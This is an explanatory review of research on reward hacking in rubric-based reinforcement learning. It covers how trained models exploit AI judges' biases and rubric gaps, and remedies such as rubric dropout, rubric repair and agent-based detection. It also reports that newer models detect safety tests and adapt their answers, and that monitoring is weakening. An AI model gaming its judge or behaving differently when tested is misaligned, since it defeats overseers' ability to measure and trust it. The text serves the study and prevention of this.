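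Training can change anything about an AI system's answers, and it pushes them toward whatever raises the judge's score. Research on actuarial formulas seldom had to deal with this pressure, because a prisoner can't change his number of past arrests. *Gaming*, which researchers call reward hacking, means raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not the system intends to cheat.

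### How training finds a judge's errors

In the experiments below, a model usually writes 8 or 16 answers to the same question, and an AI judge scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average and less likely to write answers like the others. This cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

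score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias damages training when it favors some answers over others. Suppose a judge gives 2 extra points for neat formatting. A plain answer that deserves 7 gets 7, while a neatly formatted answer that deserves 6 gets 8, so training will favor the formatting even though it came with a worse answer. Noise also sometimes gives the worse answer a higher score, but it favors no particular kind of answer, so its effects tend to cancel out over many training steps. A bias that adds the same amount to every score is harmless because training compares the answers with one another.

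A procedure that only makes a judge more consistent does not protect against gaming. It may even make gaming easier, because a judge that repeats the same mistake will keep rewarding the behavior that exploits it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this by adding known biases to a judge. A second judge checked each answer for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or a certain format, and added a bonus if it was there. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in eight such runs, and it learned to exploit the bias in six. In the worst case, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. Training without the added bias raised the score to 47.4.

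Gaming began at step 68 in the earliest run and step 478 in the latest. It tended to begin sooner when the irrelevant feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones at the start of training. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. If good answers often share a feature, training rewards that feature before the model has learned to exploit it.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

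Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges with no added bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, but the model saw only the questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one. They converted the judge's verdicts into a reward using the weighted formula from the fever example.

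A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same criteria to the same answers. For the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of verdicts in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at 300 test questions and listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They used this list to calculate an *exploitation rate*:

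exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria are worth 50 points and all three panel members reject 20 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

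The rate may have risen with the weak judge because the model's real progress slowed, not because the model got better at exploiting the judge. If the judge wrongly credits 20 points' worth of criteria at every check, the rate is 40% when the model also makes 30 points of real progress and 67% when it makes only 10.

Other measures do show that training went on too long. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for medical answers, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. Nothing in the training judge's own scores indicated that training should stop. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.32 on HealthBench and stayed there. By these measures, training with the weak judge still improved the model overall, but the second half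 of training made it worse on balance.

Using a bigger model didn't reduce exploitation. When the researchers trained models two and four times as large with the weak judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The weak judge gave wrong credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit even though the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state or support. In the rest, it accepted something close to what the criterion required but not the same. Limiting each criterion to one requirement might prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

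The panel also consisted of AI models, which can share errors, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. On a measure that balances "met" and "not met" verdicts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of that judge's new credits in medicine, but some of those rejections may have been wrong.

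The comparison also shows that an ordinary accuracy test can understate the difference between judges. GPT-4o-mini was only about 4 to 6 points behind GPT-OSS-120B when both graded answers from older GPT-4 models. The gap was much larger in training, where the model's answers kept changing in response to the judge.

### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, were:

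| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers blame the content of the rubrics. About 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or on leaving something out. It is easy to list what a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might go wrong. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the "include this" criteria also contained more false claims, but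 only because they contained more claims of every kind.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the problem went away. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerns errors and things to avoid. The panel favored the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it on 33% of questions, compared with 70% on the researchers' own test questions. But the HealthBench questions also differ in other ways.

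Even the judges without rubrics had some procedure to follow. Their instructions told them to rate five qualities, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares two procedures, and the one without rubrics already penalized the kind of answer that training had produced. The preference for the original model also comes only from AI judges, not doctors.

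### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal with a different model and different judges, but traced it to the combination rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scored its answers for *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is how well an answer meets the detailed criteria for its question. Appropriateness is how well it meets criteria that doctors wrote about the most important decision, such as whether it clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The researchers did not use the doctors' criteria in training.

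An ordinary weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing the key decision by collecting easier points. When the researchers deleted the key recommendation from the untrained model's answers, the reward fell by only 0.9 points on average. They then trained separate models with different combination rules:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
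| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training with the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half. Letting the judge read the same checklist and give one overall score avoided nearly 40% of that loss and improved coverage. Neither changing the weights nor limiting answer length made a real difference.

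This result favors the middle position, which fixes the criteria but leaves the final verdict to the judge. It is also a serious problem for applying Meehl's and Dawes's advice to training, because a sum that ranks answers well when their writers aren't trying to raise it can still be a bad target.

None of the alternatives restored appropriateness to its level before training. This may be partly because the untrained model gives cautious answers, which do well on the doctors' criteria but leave out much of what the detailed rubrics require. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures.

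The damage also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. In science, an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss. But in writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points with the weighted sum, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. Training against a summed rubric can therefore work well, though the researchers don't yet know why it did so in writing.

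### Varying the criteria during training

One easy remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time.

The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, used the full rubrics to grade the models on questions outside the training data. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave, as percentages. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, after gaming had set in.

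| Model size and subject | Best score, nothing removed | Later average, nothing removed | Later average, 30% removed | Later average, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
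| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Removing criteria raised the later average in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were removed at each step, compared with 21.5 points when all were used.

In every row, the model trained on full rubrics was better at its best point than any model was later. A developer who knew when to stop would therefore gain more from stopping early than from continuing with fewer criteria. But finding that point requires a better judge than the one used in training, and picking the best score in hindsight slightly overstates the model's performance. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained only one model under each condition, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

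Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are missing only 25% of the time. Removing them as a pair raises that to 50%, and this version did better in both subjects and at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers made results worse, with the largest model's later average in medicine at 27.0, lower than with no remedy.

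### Repairing a rubric before training

Another approach, used in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to have several AI models look for gaps in a rubric before a model can exploit them. One model writes a poor answer that meets every criterion. A second confirms that the answer has a serious flaw, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer fails. A fourth checks that the revision catches the flaw and hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

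In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until a repair to the rubric added the missing check.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of questions, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics had hardly any more criteria than the originals. Having a model describe possible flaws, without writing an answer that contained them, raised accuracy only to 71.7%. This fits RubricBench, where judges gained almost nothing from revising their own criteria. A concrete bad answer shows what the rubric fails to catch, which rereading the rubric may not reveal.

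The benefit depends on which model writes the rubrics. On one benchmark, repair raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

The team also trained three small models on 2,000 prompts. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other AI-written rubrics. This is only indirect evidence of less gaming, since a rubric can improve training in other ways. The repaired rubrics kept their lead when the scoring adjusted for length and style, which gamed answers often inflate. But any mistakes made by the AI model that confirms the flaws will end up in the rubric.

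A rubric repaired before training can still have gaps that appear only as the model changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) therefore revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require.

### Detecting gaming

Developers can also watch for gaming and stop training when it begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the questions, rubrics, answers and scores in the training logs. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a suspicious change, and narrows down when it began. The researchers had added the biases themselves, so they could calculate roughly when gaming started in each run.

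The agent detected gaming in all six runs. Four of its estimates of when it began fell within the range the researchers calculated, and the other two were five and six steps too early. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Gaming may be easier to see as a change over time than in any single answer, which can look good on its own.

All six runs contained gaming, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias, while an ordinary judge may have many.

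Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without another judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its instructions, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. As the model learns what the criteria require, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

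### Secret criteria and changing criteria

Keeping criteria secret protects a test better than it protects training. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the criteria along with each question, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. Training the model without showing it the criteria never raised the score that high. The answers written with the criteria may have been more useful, and following a list of requirements isn't gaming in itself. But patients won't supply such a list, so the score no longer shows how the model would answer them.

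Keeping the rubric secret helps much less during training. The models that learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini never saw a rubric. They learned from their rewards what the judge would accept.

A developer can get more from secrecy by keeping some criteria out of training. The doctors' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* revealed damage that the detailed rubrics had hidden. Such criteria stay useful only while nobody trains on them. They also become a target if a developer repeatedly tries new versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best on them.

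Keeping a rubric secret also makes it harder for doctors to object that a criterion is wrong, for other researchers to repeat the evaluation, and for a company whose model scored badly to challenge the result. In the Denver dispute over police bullets, the people involved accepted the outcome after helping to choose the criteria. Exam boards publish the syllabus and past papers but not next year's questions. The maker of a benchmark could make a similar compromise by publishing the qualities it tests and some old criteria while keeping the current ones private.

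Changing the criteria makes scores harder to compare. Suppose an answer meets 6 of 10 equally weighted criteria, for a score of 60%. Graded on a random five of them, it could score anything from 20% to 100%, and would typically land about 16 points away from 60%. Two equally good answers graded on different halves of the rubric could easily get very different scores.

Yang, Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by grading every answer to a question with the same reduced list within a training step, and by using the full rubric for evaluation. Training can vary which criteria it uses without making the final scores less comparable. Revising the criteria themselves is more disruptive, because someone has to regrade the earlier answers before comparing them with later ones.

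A model that recognizes a test may also give the answers evaluators expect, and OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring systems in use may not make up for this, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening.

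### Gaming judges that have no script

Defenders of procedures can reply that an evaluator without a written procedure still produces a score that AI systems can learn to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that used reward models, which learn from examples to give each answer a single score, without written criteria. As training went on, the quality of the answers rose and then fell, just as it later did with rubrics. *Chasing the Tail* attributes such failures to rewards that don't reliably distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, and proposes rubrics as a remedy.

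Judges without a rubric can also miss the damage. In an experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a model trained with one of the biased judges fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions. Its score on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that this judge happened to favor the habits the model had learned.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers used the same AI judge with and without a checklist, keeping the instructions nearly the same, and also tried two reward models. They concluded that training with the checklist was more effective. However, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers instead of repeatedly searching for higher scores, so training probably put less pressure on the judge than in the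 experiments where gaming appeared.

These results give developers little reason to drop their criteria. In medicine, the overall score that did better than a weighted sum still came from a judge that had been given the full checklist.
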